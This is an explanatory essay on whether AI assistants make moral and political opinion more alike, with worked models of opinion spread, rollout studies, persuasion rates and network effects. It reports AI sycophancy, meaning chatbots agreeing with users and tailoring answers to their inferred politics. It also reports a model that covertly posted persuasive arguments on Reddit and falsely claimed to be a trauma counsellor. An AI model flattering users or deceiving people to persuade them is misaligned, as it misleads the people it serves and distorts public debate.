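# Can widespread use of AI assistants make moral and political opinion more alike across societies?

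## What it means for opinion to become more alike, and how a media rollout can show it

An AI assistant is a general-purpose chatbot or built-in writing tool, such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok or DeepSeek, that answers questions and drafts text on request. People in most countries can now use one, and some of their requests are moral or political, such as whether assisted dying is wrong, what a carbon tax would do, or how to word a complaint to a member of parliament. A few companies train the models that produce the answers. A teacher in Nairobi and a retired engineer in Lyon can therefore get answers to the same question from the same model, whereas few newspapers or schoolbooks have had readers so far apart.

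Some researchers expect widespread use of AI assistants to make moral and political opinion more alike across societies. Others expect assistants to divide opinion or barely change it. Societies that agree more might sign treaties more easily, but they might also find it harder to notice mistakes they share. A company that adjusted its model's answers would also slightly change what people in many countries think.

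Opinion converges, or homogenizes, when its spread falls, either within a society or between societies. Spread means how far opinions lie from their average, and it is usually measured by the standard deviation (SD) or its square, the variance. A shift in the average is easily mistaken for convergence. Suppose people rate whether divorce is ever justified on a scale from 0 (never) to 100 (always). If everyone in a country moves up 5 points, the average has shifted toward accepting divorce, but people disagree exactly as much as they did before. Opinion can also converge without the average moving, if people at both ends drift toward the middle.

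People's writing can become more alike without their opinions doing so. Two neighbours on opposite sides of a fight over rent control may both have an assistant polish their letters to the council. The letters will probably share a structure and many phrases, but the neighbours will still vote against each other. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reports that different state-of-the-art models often give highly similar answers to open-ended tasks. That finding concerns what models write, though the paper also cites studies of writing style and creative ideas to raise the possibility that the sameness carries over into human expression. *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (2025) goes further and treats language, perspective and reasoning as interrelated domains that language models narrow together. The three may well be related, but less varied writing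 does not establish that people's convictions have become less varied. Showing that requires surveys or evidence of behaviour such as voting.

### Disagreement within societies and between them

The spread of opinion across several societies splits exactly into two parts:

total variance = average variance within societies + variance of the societies' averages

Each society counts in proportion to its population. Suppose two societies of equal size average 40 and 60, and each has a standard deviation of 20. The variance within each is 400. Each average is 10 points from the joint average of 50, so the variance between the societies is 100. The total variance is 500, and one-fifth of it is between the societies.

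Real countries differ from one another less than that, relative to the disagreement inside them. *Culture, Ethnicity and Diversity* (Desmet, Ortuño-Ortín and Wacziarg, 2015) measures both kinds of difference in 76 countries, using answers from the World Values Survey, a long-running international poll of norms and attitudes. The paper focuses on ethnic groups within countries and finds that only 1 to 2% of the variance in answers lies between those groups. The share between countries is about five times larger, or roughly 5 to 10%, and the rest is disagreement among people in the same country.

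An assistant that erased every difference between countries but left disagreement within each country unchanged would lower the variance of world opinion by a tenth at most, and its standard deviation by about 5%. A researcher who tracked only the pooled figure could easily miss the change. Yet a small share of the variance can still matter a great deal. Desmet and colleagues found civil conflict more likely in countries where cultural differences line up with ethnic ones, even though this overlap accounts for a very small share of the total variance. A claim that opinion is converging is therefore incomplete unless it specifies whether differences are shrinking between countries or within them.

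### Pull and push

A simple model shows how an assistant could shrink either part. Let its answers on some question sit at a fixed point on the scale, and let each user move some fraction of the way toward that point. The fraction is the pull:

new opinion = old opinion + pull × (assistant's position − old opinion)

With the assistant at 70 and a pull of 0.05, each person moves 5% of the way to 70. A person at 10 moves up 3 points to 13, a person at 60 moves up half a point, and a person at 90 moves down a point to 89. If the whole population uses the assistant and feels the same pull, the gap between any two people shrinks by 5%, and so does the SD, from 20 to 19. The variance falls by almost 10%, because it is the square of the SD. If a random half of the population uses it, the SD falls by about half as much, to roughly 19.5, and a small average difference appears between users and non-users.

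With an equal push, by contrast, an assistant might move everyone up 2 points. The average would then rise by 2 and the SD would stay the same, until some people reached the end of the scale. *Persuasion in Parallel* (Coppock 2019), a book manuscript on political persuasion, gives some reason to expect pushes. It argues that everyone responds to persuasive information by updating in the same direction and by about the same amount. If assistants work like that, they could change what a society thinks without reducing its disagreements. But Coppock's claim is about information that argues a case, and an assistant that simply gives its usual answer may act more like a pull. People already past the assistant's position would show which it is, because the person at 90 should move back toward 70 under a pull and on to 92 under a push.

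The assistant, again at 70 with a pull of 0.05, can narrow or widen the gap between the two societies that average 40 and 60, depending on who uses it. If a random half of each society uses it, the first society's average rises by half of 5% of 30 points, or 0.75, and the second's rises by half of 5% of 10 points, or 0.25. The gap falls from 20 to 19.5. If everyone in the second society uses the assistant and nobody in the first does, only the second society's average moves, to 60.5, and the gap grows to 20.5.

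| Who uses the assistant | First society's average | Second society's average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 40 | 60 | 20 |
| Half of each society | 40.75 | 60.25 | 19.5 |
| Everyone in both | 41.5 | 60.5 | 19 |
| Nobody in the first, everyone in the second | 40 | 60.5 | 20.5 |
| One-fifth of the first, three-fifths of the second | 40.3 | 60.3 | 20 |

The bottom row shows the break-even point. The first society starts three times as far from the assistant as the second, so the gap narrows as long as the second society uses the assistant less than three times as much as the first. Above that ratio, the gap widens, even though the assistant's answers and pull are the same for both. The same arithmetic applies to groups within one country, such as graduates and non-graduates, or the young and the old.

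The model also gives the assistant the same position in both societies, which may be wrong. It could instead answer at 40 in the first society and at 60 in the second, in line with local opinion. If everyone uses it, opinion converges within each society, with the SD falling from 20 to 19, but the gap between the societies stays at 20.

### Finding a cause in a staggered rollout

Comparing users with non-users will not isolate a medium's effect on opinion, because people choose their media. Someone who asks an assistant about immigration every day probably differed from their neighbours before the first question. A randomized trial removes that problem for short exposures. But Price and Dahl (2012), in *Using Natural Experiments to Study the Impact of Media on the Family*, point out that researchers have very little ability to control what people watch or read over years, which is the timescale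 that matters for values. Economists therefore look for natural experiments, in which something outside people's control determines who gets a medium.

In a staggered rollout, a medium arrives in different places at different times, for reasons unrelated to local opinion. Suppose one region gets a television transmitter in 1960 and another gets one in 1965. Between surveys in 1959 and 1964, average opinion rises from 40 to 46 in the first region and from 45 to 49 in the second. Opinion rose 6 points in the region with television and 4 points in the region still without it, so the estimated effect of television is 2 points. This method, called difference-in-differences, subtracts the change in places without the medium from the change over the same period in places that received it. The regions can start at different levels because each is compared with its own earlier average.

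Comparing the two regions requires parallel trends, meaning that without the transmitter, opinion in both would have changed by the same amount. It also requires no anticipation, meaning that people did not already change their views in expectation of the medium. Nobody can observe what the first region would have done without television, so researchers cannot prove parallel trends directly and must rely on indirect checks. Price and Dahl describe several. Opinion in both groups should have changed by the same amount before the medium arrived. Access next year should not predict opinion this year; if it does, something else, such as rising income, is probably driving both. It also helps to know how the company or ministry chose its sites. If cable operators went first to villages that were cheap to connect, the order is less suspicious than if they went first to villages where people wanted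 what cable had to show.

Terrain can make access to media closer to random. Price and Dahl give the example of Olken's work on Indonesia, where two similar villages near each other can have very different television reception because a mountain stands between one of them and the transmitter. Olken modelled signal strength from the topography and separated the predictable part, which depends on things like elevation and distance to a major city, from the accidental part. He compared villages using only the accidental part, which is unlikely to be related to villagers' political opinions because people rarely choose where to live for the reception.

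A rollout study that compares averages can find a shift in opinion, but opinion can shift without converging. To find a fall in spread, the researcher has to run the same comparison on the standard deviation of opinion in each place, or on the gap between groups. This requires a separate assumption of parallel trends, because two regions whose averages would have risen together without the rollout might still have been growing more or less divided at different rates.

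Price and Dahl stress that a medium's total effect depends on the activities it displaces as well as on its content, and even a clean rollout measures both together. An assistant might displace a partisan website or a talk with a well-read uncle, and the effect on how much opinions vary could be quite different in each case. The measured difference will also be too small if people with access talk to people without it, because opinion will then shift in the comparison places too.

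The effect of access, which is how far a society's average opinion moves, also differs from the effect on actual users. In the two-society example, when half of the first society used the assistant, its average rose by 0.75 points, but users moved 1.5 points on average. A rollout study usually measures the smaller figure because it compares places. To recover the larger one, researchers divide by the difference in use: 0.75 divided by 0.5 is 1.5. This calculation is valid only if access changes opinion solely through use, and the result applies to the people who took up the medium because it became available. Researchers need the effect on users to estimate the pull.

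### What was wrong with older estimates

Most older studies of staggered rollouts used a regression called two-way fixed effects, which gives each place its own baseline and each year its own common change, then estimates one number for the effect of the medium. This regression can mislead because it also compares places that are just getting the medium with places that already have it. In the two-region example, suppose television raises opinion by 1 point in its first five years and by a total of 3 points after ten, and nothing else changes opinion. Between 1965 and 1970, the late region gains 1 point, while the early region, in its second five years of television, gains 2. Subtracting the early region's gain from the late region's makes television seem to lower opinion by 1 point, although its true effect is positive in both regions. Econometricians call this a forbidden comparison. Newer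 estimators avoid it by comparing each place only with places that do not yet have the medium, and Baker, Callaway and colleagues (2026) describe the options for practitioners in *Difference-in-Differences Designs*.

Hull (2026), in *How Different are Different Differences-in-Differences?*, reran 1,430 estimates from 116 economics papers with newer methods, using AI agents for most of the work. The sign changed in 12.0% or 14.9% of comparisons, depending on the newer method, and some of those changes were noise. Hull puts the chance that an old-style estimate is statistically significant but has the wrong sign at 0.7 to 2.4%. Proserpio (2026), in *Do Modern Difference-in-Differences Estimators Change Published Findings in Business Research?*, applied Hull's protocol to 355 estimates from 40 papers and found more frequent sign changes, in 18.0% and 25.1% of comparisons. The disagreements clustered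 in a few papers, in data where units enter and leave, and in designs where every unit eventually gets the treatment. The last of these is a concern for broadcasting research because television eventually reached almost everywhere, and a study whose data run to that point has no places without television left for comparison.

Chiu, Lan and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Panel Analysis under Parallel Trends*, reanalysed 49 political science studies from three leading journals. In three of the studies, at least one newer estimator gave the opposite sign. Low statistical power seems to be the more serious weakness, since far more of the studies could not rule out that a mild and realistic departure from parallel trends had produced the whole result. Chiu and colleagues note that this does not make the studies wrong, but it does mean that an old estimate deserves more trust when it rests on an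 accident such as terrain, and on many separate places, than when it merely comes from an up-to-date estimator.

### The persuasion rate

Rollouts differ in how many people they reach and in how many of those people already agree, so raw effects are hard to compare. A gain of half a point in a party's vote might reflect a feeble message that everyone heard or a powerful one that few did. The persuasion rate corrects for this. It is the share of people reached by a message, and not already on its side, whom it wins over. DellaVigna and Gentzkow (2009), in *Persuasion*, a survey of the field, give the formula:

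persuasion rate = (difference in outcome ÷ difference in exposure) × 1 ÷ (1 − share already persuaded)

Suppose a new channel reaches some towns and not others. In the towns that have it, exposure to its message is 10 percentage points higher and the party it favours gains 0.5 points. Dividing 0.5 by 10 gives 5 new votes for every 100 people newly exposed. If half of those 100 would have voted for the party anyway, only 50 were open to persuasion, so the persuasion rate is 5 out of 50, or 10%. These adjustments can be very large. In an example from DellaVigna and Gentzkow, mailers that raise turnout by one point have a persuasion rate of 50%, because only a tenth of the group receives them and 80% of the targeted people would have voted anyway.

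The share already persuaded is hard to measure because it refers to what people would have done without the message. Researchers often use the outcome in the comparison group instead, which DellaVigna and Gentzkow consider acceptable when few people there saw the message or when the effect is small. Exposure can also be hard to measure. When a study does not record it, DellaVigna and Gentzkow assume that the whole treated group got the message and nobody else did, which makes the resulting rate a lower bound.

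In *Learning the Effect of Persuasion via Difference-in-Differences* (2024), Jun and Lee show how to estimate the rate from rollouts, including staggered ones. The ordinary average effect on exposed people understates persuasion because it includes people who already agreed and so could not be won over. Their correction is exact if the message drives nobody away from the position it favours. If there is such a backlash, it gives a lower bound. In an earlier article, *Identifying the Effect of Persuasion* (2023), they warn that the commonly used measure often overstates the true causal rate. This could happen in the example of the new channel, where the formula assumed that half were already persuaded. If the people the channel newly reached were less friendly to the party than the average voter, with only 30% already on its side, the rate would be 5 out of 70, or about 7%.

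Backlash can drive opinions further apart while barely changing the average. If six people in a hundred move toward a message and five move away, the net gain is one percentage point, and a study of averages would show almost no change.

The persuasion rate is also closely related to the pull. DellaVigna and Gentzkow derive their formula from the assumption that a message persuades a constant fraction of the people it reaches who do not yet agree. That is the pull model for a yes-or-no question, with the pull toward 100% agreement. If 40% of one society and 60% of another support a policy, and everyone in both is exposed to a message with a persuasion rate of 10%, support rises to 46% and 64%, and the gap narrows from 20 points to 18. Disagreement within a society can still grow. On a yes-or-no question it is greatest when people split evenly, so the first society becomes more divided as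 its support rises from 40% to 46%.

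## The case that assistants will make opinion more alike

People who expect convergence largely agree on how it would happen but disagree about whether to welcome it. In *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought*, Zhivar Sourati, Alireza Ziabari and Morteza Dehghani of the University of Southern California argue that people who rely on the same few models will come to write, see the world and reason in similar ways, which they see as a loss. John Burn-Murdoch of the Financial Times and the philosopher Dan Williams think assistants could reverse some of what social media did to politics by drawing people back toward moderate or expert opinion.

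### Convergence as a loss

Sourati and colleagues value variety mainly because it helps groups. They cite John Stuart Mill's view that a person can know a subject only by hearing what people of every opinion say about it. They also cite research in which groups of people who reason differently outperformed groups of the most able individuals. If that is right, an assistant could improve each person's thinking a little and still leave a society worse at solving problems.

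Their causal chain starts with the training data. A language model learns to predict the next word in a large collection of text, which overrepresents English and the people who write most of it. Training also favours frequent patterns over rare ones, so minority views can appear even less often in the model's answers than in the data. Developers then use human ratings to train the model to give the kind of answer that raters prefer, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Sourati and colleagues cite evidence that this step makes a model's writing less varied. Companies hire raters in many countries, but according to USC Dornsife's *AI is changing more than your writing*, an account of a related paper from the same group, they train those raters to apply standardized Western criteria.

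The USC group calls the resulting outlook WHELM, for Western, high-income, educated, liberal and male. On moral questions, it gives more weight to individual freedom and fairness, and less to tradition, authority and community. Users can ask a model to answer as someone else, but the results are often crude. When researchers asked one model what a person with impaired vision thought about immigration, the answer began with a remark about being unable to see the US-Mexican border.

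Switching to another company's assistant may not help much either. The Argument's *Are you there Grok?* (2026) puts ChatGPT's audience at roughly 900 million people a week and points out that only the largest companies and states can afford the hardware for a leading model. Those companies train on overlapping data and hire from the same pool of a few thousand researchers. AI answers are also replacing a more varied set of sources. The Argument cites a study in which the share of searches that ended without a click rose from 54% to 72% when Google showed an AI summary above the results.

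Books, schools and search engines also spread common ideas, but Sourati and colleagues think assistants are different because a reader has to work a book's ideas into what they already know, and the result varies from reader to reader. An assistant can supply the finished reasoning and the wording, and users often accept a suggestion that seems good enough instead of composing their own. Sourati and colleagues also cite experiments in which people who wrote with an opinionated assistant shifted their views toward its position.

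People publish text that an assistant helped them write, developers train the next model on that text, and Dehghani expects each cycle to reinforce the last.

Sourati and colleagues accept that some standardization can be beneficial. Too much variety makes it harder for people to coordinate, and a standard language can protect speakers of dialects from prejudice. They also acknowledge that nobody has yet tracked the effects of relying on assistants for years. Their evidence is strongest on what models produce and how people write with them, and much weaker on lasting changes in what people believe.

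### Convergence as a gain

In a Financial Times article of 28 March 2026, excerpted in Language Log's *AI ↔ Social Media?* (2026), Burn-Murdoch sorts media by who gets to publish. The printing press and TikTok let many more people publish and amplified radical voices. Radio and television were expensive to enter, so elites and experts dominated them. He thinks chatbots probably belong with radio and television, and expects them to "nudge people away from the most extreme positions". UnHerd (2026) quotes this phrase, and its critic calls his analysis of survey data questionable at best.

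Williams had made a similar argument earlier that month. Roper (2026), in *Can AI save the integrity of our news systems?*, welcomes the prospect and quotes Williams's description of language models as "a technocratising force" that returns influence to experts. The argument depends on the view, summarized in Hvylya's *Anti-social media*, that social media helped populists less by spreading fake news than by showing voters how many others shared their non-elite views, which made it easier to organize around them. Someone who asks an assistant gets something closer to the expert answer and doesn't see how many others share their views. In Hvylya's *LLMs as new intelligence bureaus*, Williams compares this to the journalist Walter Lippmann's proposal, about a century ago, for expert bodies that would assemble facts and explain them to the public.

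In *Pro-social media*, the journalist Dylan Matthews works through the comparison with television in more detail. In the mid-1960s, he recalls, 90% of the American televisions in use at dinner time were showing one of three network newscasts. The three networks' coverage converged because they had little to gain from being different, as each channel does when there are dozens. Matthews expects something similar from assistants because, unlike a social media feed, an assistant behaves almost identically for everyone until a user gives it context. After a US immigration agent shot and killed a driver, Renee Good, in Minneapolis, users of X asked Grok whether she had been trying to run him over. Grok said she had not, which angered many conservatives in the thread, and Matthews reports that Claude, GPT and Gemini gave similar answers.

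That example concerns a factual question, what a video shows. Two people can agree on what happened in a shooting, or on what a carbon tax would cost, and still want opposite policies. Matthews and Williams make a good case that assistants could narrow disagreements about facts, but moral and political opinion would become more alike only to the extent that it depends on those facts or that assistants also influence what people value.

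Writers who expect assistants to make opinion more alike also see risks in this. Matthews notes that in 1961 the head of CBS fired the reporter Howard K. Smith for editorializing in favour of the Freedom Riders, who were challenging segregation in the South, and that a few years later the same comments would have been unremarkable. The Argument warns that a shared view of reality may be false, and that whoever controls the dominant models could train them to be hostile to liberal democracy. Matthews also worries that sycophancy, an assistant's tendency to agree with its user, would lead it to give different users different answers.

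The same assistant may well look like the moderate expert of the hopeful version in one country and the Western liberal of the gloomy version in another. Suppose its answers on whether divorce is ever justified average 70 on a scale from 0 to 100, and users move 5% of the way toward that score. In a country that averages 68, people at both ends move inward and the average barely changes, which looks like moderation. In a country that averages 30, disagreement shrinks by the same proportion, but nearly everyone moves in the same direction and the average rises by 2 points. People there could reasonably call that foreign influence.

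### How a network can amplify a small edit

People encounter AI when they read each other's posts as well as when they consult an assistant. For more than two years LinkedIn offered a tool that rewrote members' posts, and X has a button that asks Grok to explain other people's posts. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) built a mathematical model of a social network in which AI edits the messages people exchange.

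Everyone in the model starts with an original opinion and never entirely lets go of it. Their stubbornness, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight they keep on that opinion. The AI has a fixed position and moves each message some fraction of the way toward it. Each round has two steps:

message others see = writer's opinion + pull × (AI's position − writer's opinion)

reader's next opinion = stubbornness × reader's original opinion + (1 − stubbornness) × average message the reader sees

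The average in the second step gives more weight to the people who influence the reader most. The pull changes the message but not the writer's own opinion, so the AI changes opinions only when other people read the message.

Suppose a population's opinions average 50, the AI's position is 70, the pull is 0.05 and stubbornness is 0.2. In the first round, the AI moves the average message from 50 to 51. Readers keep a fifth of their original opinion and take the rest from the messages, so their average becomes 0.2 × 50 + 0.8 × 51 = 50.8. They write their next messages based on their new opinions, and the AI edits those too.

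| Round | Average opinion before the round | Average message others see | Average opinion after the round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 51 | 50.8 |
| 2 | 50.8 | 51.8 | 51.4 |
| 3 | 51.4 | 52.3 | 51.9 |
| Long run | 53.3 | 54.2 | 53.3 |

The average eventually rises by 3.3 points, although a single round of edits to the original opinions would shift the messages by only 1 point. Tsirtsis and colleagues prove a general formula for this amplification:

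long-run shift = one-off shift × (1 − stubbornness) ÷ (stubbornness + (1 − stubbornness) × pull)

Here, that is 1 × 0.8 ÷ 0.24, or 3.3 points. The result depends heavily on stubbornness. If stubbornness were 0.6 instead of 0.2, the long-run shift would be only about 0.65 points, less than the one-off shift. With this pull, the network amplifies the edit only if stubbornness is below about 0.49. The formula also assumes that everyone is equally stubborn, that AI edits every message, that influence is balanced, so nobody has an outsized audience, and that readers take the edited messages at face value. If readers recognized AI prose and discounted it, the effect would be smaller.

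Tsirtsis and colleagues used simulations to relax some of these assumptions. They took a real Twitter network of about 80,000 users, let up to 60% of them edit every post with Google's Gemma 3 model, and based the edits on how Gemma had actually rewritten human posts. On abortion, average opinion shifted by up to 8.9 times the one-off bias. But they chose a range of values for stubbornness instead of measuring it, so the 8.9 figure is a possible result of the simulation, not a prediction of what would happen on Twitter.

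The same equations can be solved for the spread of opinion as well as the average. Suppose two equally large societies average 40 and 60, with the same AI and the same stubbornness, and people read everyone in their own society equally but nobody in the other. The averages stay at 40 and 60 without AI but settle at 45 and 61.7 with it, so the gap falls from 20 points to 16.7. Disagreement within each society settles at the same level with or without AI, because everyone there reads the same mix of messages. If people instead read everyone in both societies equally, the gap falls to 4 points with or without AI.

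Tsirtsis and colleagues compare the AI to an invisible neighbour whose opinion never changes. In their example, the neighbour makes societies more alike only when they have no other acquaintances in common. That suggests AI editing could affect differences between countries whose people rarely read each other's writing more than it affects disagreement among people who already talk to each other.

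### Shared and personalized writing help

Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen (2026), in *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use*, model writing style instead of opinion. Each writer has a preferred style and gives some weight, called conformity, to the assistant's style. If everyone's conformity is 0.5, every writer ends up halfway between their preferred style and the assistant's, so two writers whose styles began 20 units apart finish 10 apart.

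Suppose the developer creates a feedback loop by repeatedly retraining the shared assistant on what its users write. In the model, if all the writers are equally conformist, the same two still finish 10 units apart. Retraining changes only the style they gather around, which becomes the average of the writers' own preferred styles, weighted by how much each contributes to the training data. The assistant's original slant eventually disappears. Dehghani's worry could still hold if English speakers supply most of the new text, because the average would then be close to their styles, or if some writers conform more than others. In simulations with unequal conformity, retraining left less variety than a fixed assistant.

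Personalization makes a larger difference. If each writer has their own version of the assistant and two-thirds of its new training material comes from that writer, the pair finish 15 units apart. If all of it comes from that writer, they return to their original distance of 20 units. In simulations of 100 writers, full personalization left about three times as much variety as no personalization.

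Thejaswi and colleagues also explain why people might conform more than is good for them collectively. Suppose a writer gains from sounding standard, loses something by abandoning their own voice, and enjoys being distinguishable from others. If the gain has a weight of 3 and the other two have a weight of 1 each, each writer does best by moving two-thirds of the way to the assistant's style, but all of them would be better off moving only halfway. This happens because a writer who becomes less distinctive also makes everyone else less distinctive, and has no reason to take their loss into account.

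None of these numbers comes from real writers. The results would also apply to opinion only if people adjusted their convictions the way they adjust their prose in the model, which seems doubtful when a conviction matters to them.

### A simulation of group discussion

Grisold and Schneider (2026), in *GenAI as an 'Invisible Hand' in Opinion Dynamics*, simulated changes in opinion using conversations instead of equations. Language models played all the people in 50,000 group discussions of 50 controversial statements, such as whether parents should have the right to genetically modify their unborn children. Each simulated person rated a statement on a five-point scale, read the views of another person and sometimes of an assistant, and rated it again, over seven rounds.

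An assistant told to stay neutral changed the average rating by 0.07 points in mixed groups and by 0.12 points in groups of similar people, compared with discussions that had no assistant. Grisold and Schneider attribute the difference to like-minded groups talking themselves into stronger positions, which a neutral assistant interrupts. This fits the hopeful version of the case. Personalization made little difference while the assistant stayed neutral, but when it was told to disagree, giving it the person's profile raised its effect in mixed groups from 0.12 to 0.21 points.

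Like the two mathematical models, the simulation is not an observation of real people, and Grisold and Schneider present their findings as hypotheses. A language model playing a stubborn person may be more or less easily persuaded by another model's argument than a real stubborn person would be. The effects are also small, and most come from assistants that were explicitly told whether to agree.

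### What would have to be true

Assistants' answers also depend on what their developers want. Anthropic's *Claude's constitution*, which sets out how the company wants its assistant to behave, says Claude should avoid making people's views more alike. So at least one large developer takes the possibility seriously, but its stated aim is not evidence of how Claude's answers affect people's opinions.

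Both versions of the case require assistants to give similar answers to people whose opinions start far apart. The two societies that never read each other move closer because the AI's position is the same in both. An AI that matched local opinion would leave the gap unchanged. The AI's pull on opinion also has to be large enough to matter. With a pull of 0.01 instead of 0.05, the gap would fall only from 20 points to 19.2.

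The influence also has to last, and the network model supports the case less strongly than its headline result suggests. People in the model never give up their original opinions, so the two societies would drift back to 40 and 60 if the AI stopped editing their messages. Permanent convergence would require either constant exposure or a change in the opinions people return to when exposure ends.

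## The case that assistants will divide opinion or hardly move it

Other researchers doubt that opinions will become more alike. Some expect assistants to divide people, because assistants tend to agree with their users, can remember them from one conversation to the next, and come from companies and states with different politics. Others expect hardly any change, because people paid to take part in an experiment are much easier to persuade than people busy with their daily lives.

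### Division between individuals

*Risks from AI persuasion*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, made an early case that assistants will divide opinion. It argues that training a model on users' feedback will teach it to tell people what they want to hear. Chatbots do seem to do this. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), people talked through 30 decision tasks with an ordinary chatbot, which was more likely to agree than to disagree with them in all 30. When it answered the study's standard opening messages, it gave more arguments for the user's side than against it in 24 tasks, and more against it in only 2.

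An assistant can also work out what a user would like to hear. Felix Simon and Sacha Altay note in *Generative AI and elections* that ChatGPT and Gemini can store a user's preferences, and that even without a profile, models can infer ideological traits from what someone types. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) reports that ChatGPT adjusted its answers to the politics it inferred from a user's earlier statements.

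An assistant that simply agrees with each user does not divide people, though, because it leaves them where they are. To drive them apart, it has to take more extreme positions than theirs. Suppose each user moves 5% of the way toward the assistant's position, which is always 20% further from the midpoint of 50 than the user's own. For someone at 90, the assistant's position is 98, so they move to 90.4, while someone at 10 moves to 9.6. The standard deviation of opinion rises from 20 to 20.2, whereas an assistant with one fixed position would have lowered it to 19.

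A flattering assistant could also divide people by replacing conversations with those who disagree with them. If someone used to argue about immigration with a colleague who disagreed, and now asks the assistant instead, they lose an influence that was pulling them toward the colleague's view. Experiments that compare talking to an assistant with having no conversation would not detect this effect.

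### Division between parties

Conservatives and progressives could also come to use different assistants. Simon, in *AI is persuasive, but that's not the real problem for democracy*, predicts that people will discount or avoid models they distrust, as they already do with news media. He offers this as a reason to expect little persuasion, but it would also produce partisan audiences. *Risks from AI persuasion* describes an extreme case in which people keep themselves and their children away from rival AIs for fear of manipulation and end up in "completely isolated ideological clades".

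If people choose assistants for their reputation but get much the same answers from all of them, their choice of assistant will do little to divide their opinions. For example, Grok's account of the Minneapolis shooting angered many conservatives on X, but rival assistants gave similar answers.

Assistants might help parties understand each other. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026), Democrats badly underestimated how much Republicans cared about buying environmentally friendly products. Talking to a chatbot that played a Republican made their estimates more accurate, because its answers were closer to Republicans' actual views than their own beliefs were. Talking to a chatbot that played a member of the other party also reduced hostility. But people can dislike their opponents less and still disagree with them as much as before, so this is not evidence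 that opinion converges.

### Division between countries

A government has more control than a political party over which assistants people use. It can block foreign assistants and pressure domestic companies over their models' answers. Everyone in the country might then use assistants whose answers reflect the same political position, and opinion could become more uniform within each country but differ more between countries.

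Suppose two equally large countries average 40 and 60 on some question, each with a standard deviation of 20, and their national assistants have positions of 30 and 70. If everyone moves 5% of the way toward their own country's assistant, the standard deviation within each country falls from 20 to 19, but the averages move to 39.5 and 60.5, so the gap between them grows from 20 points to 21. The total variance across both countries still falls, from 500 to about 471. A researcher who looked only at total variance would conclude that opinion was converging and miss the growing gap between the countries.

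National assistants widen the gap between two countries only if the assistants differ by more than the countries' average opinions do. The gap grows in the example because each assistant is more extreme than its country's average. If the assistants were at 45 and 55, the gap would shrink to 19.5 points, even though each country still had its own assistant. So to tell whether Chinese and American models would push opinion apart, we have to compare the difference between their answers with the difference between Chinese and American public opinion.

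### Why persuasive ability may not amount to influence

Most people who expect little change accept that AI can persuade. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, cites an experiment in which more than 42,000 people in the UK discussed politics with language models. Their views moved by about 10 points on average on a scale from 0 to 100. But Simon calls persuasiveness the "easy" part, arguing that it is difficult to get someone's attention and harder still to shift a view they already hold.

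In Simon and Altay's account, a message has to be produced, reach people and hold their attention before it can persuade them. AI makes production much cheaper, but voters already see more political messages than they can take in. Most people also get their news from a few sources they trust, and AI cannot easily create that trust. Simon and Altay point out that a poor smartphone video shared by the BBC will have more impact than a polished one from an ordinary social media user.

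Cost estimates give this argument some support. Simon cites a study by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that put the price of AI persuasion at $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. But Hedrih (2026) reports in *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?* that the same study found traditional methods currently scale better. The lower price is of limited use to a campaign that cannot get many people to start a conversation with a chatbot.

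People who do listen will also hear from the other side. Stafford, in *Language models are persuasive*, expects the original causes of a belief to regain their influence after a persuasive conversation. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) raises the possibility that AI content made for opposing sides will cancel out.

Two opposing campaigns can leave average opinion unchanged and still change its spread. Suppose opinion is measured from 0 to 100, and one campaign pulls everyone 5% of the way toward 0 while the other pulls everyone 5% of the way toward 100. Someone at 50 stays put, someone at 20 moves up 3 points and someone at 80 moves down 3, so opinion converges. If each campaign reaches only its own side, the person at 20 moves to 19 and the person at 80 to 81, so opinion diverges. The campaigns leave everyone's opinion unchanged only if they push each person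 by equal amounts in opposite directions.

Forethought, a research organization that studies the effects of advanced AI, published a broader assessment in October 2026. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings but (probably) not in the world*, counts almost any deliberate social influence as persuasion, including building relationships, attracting attention and lying. By that standard, Linch's best guess is that current AI is more persuasive than the median person but less persuasive than the median professional, such as a salesperson making a sale. AI beats expert debaters and canvassers in experiments, but the tasks are narrow. In one experiment, it was nearly three times as effective as professional fundraisers, though the donations at stake were fractions of a pound.

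Linch also gives a reason to think that experiments understate what AI can do. In an internal OpenAI test, contractors rated the arguments of a 2024 model, GPT-4o, at about the 78th percentile of human arguments. When researchers in Zurich secretly let the same model post on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds, it reached the 98th percentile of users. It also freely made false claims, including that it was a trauma counsellor. The two percentiles measure different things. The Reddit users had also asked for counterarguments, so the result is weak evidence about people who have not. Linch gives more weight to how little AI persuasion is visible in the world, though with moderate uncertainty.

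### The 2026 midterms

Both parties had reason to use whatever worked in the US midterm elections of November 2026. *AI in the 2026 Midterm Elections*, a forecast published before the vote, predicted that one side, probably the Republicans, would make most of the political use of AI, and that this could give it a systematic advantage. Deck (2026), in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*, reports that spending was more than 3,000 times as high as in 2024, which implies a 2024 total of little more than $60,000. About 90% of the ads came from groups affiliated with the Republicans, so the forecast was right about which side would use AI more in advertising, but the Republicans lost badly.

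In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) treats this as evidence that success in experiments has not carried over to politics. If the ads had worked, Republicans should have done better than the polls predicted, but in key races the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points. Campaigns also acknowledged that the ads were not very effective.

Chatbots that text voters are closer to what researchers test, because the voter can reply. Tadepalli cites CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* on one campaign in which only 1.7% of targeted voters replied. Of those, 10 to 20% stayed in the conversation for an hour or more. Even if everyone who replied had moved by the 10 points seen in the British experiment, the average opinion of all targeted voters would have moved by only 0.17 points.

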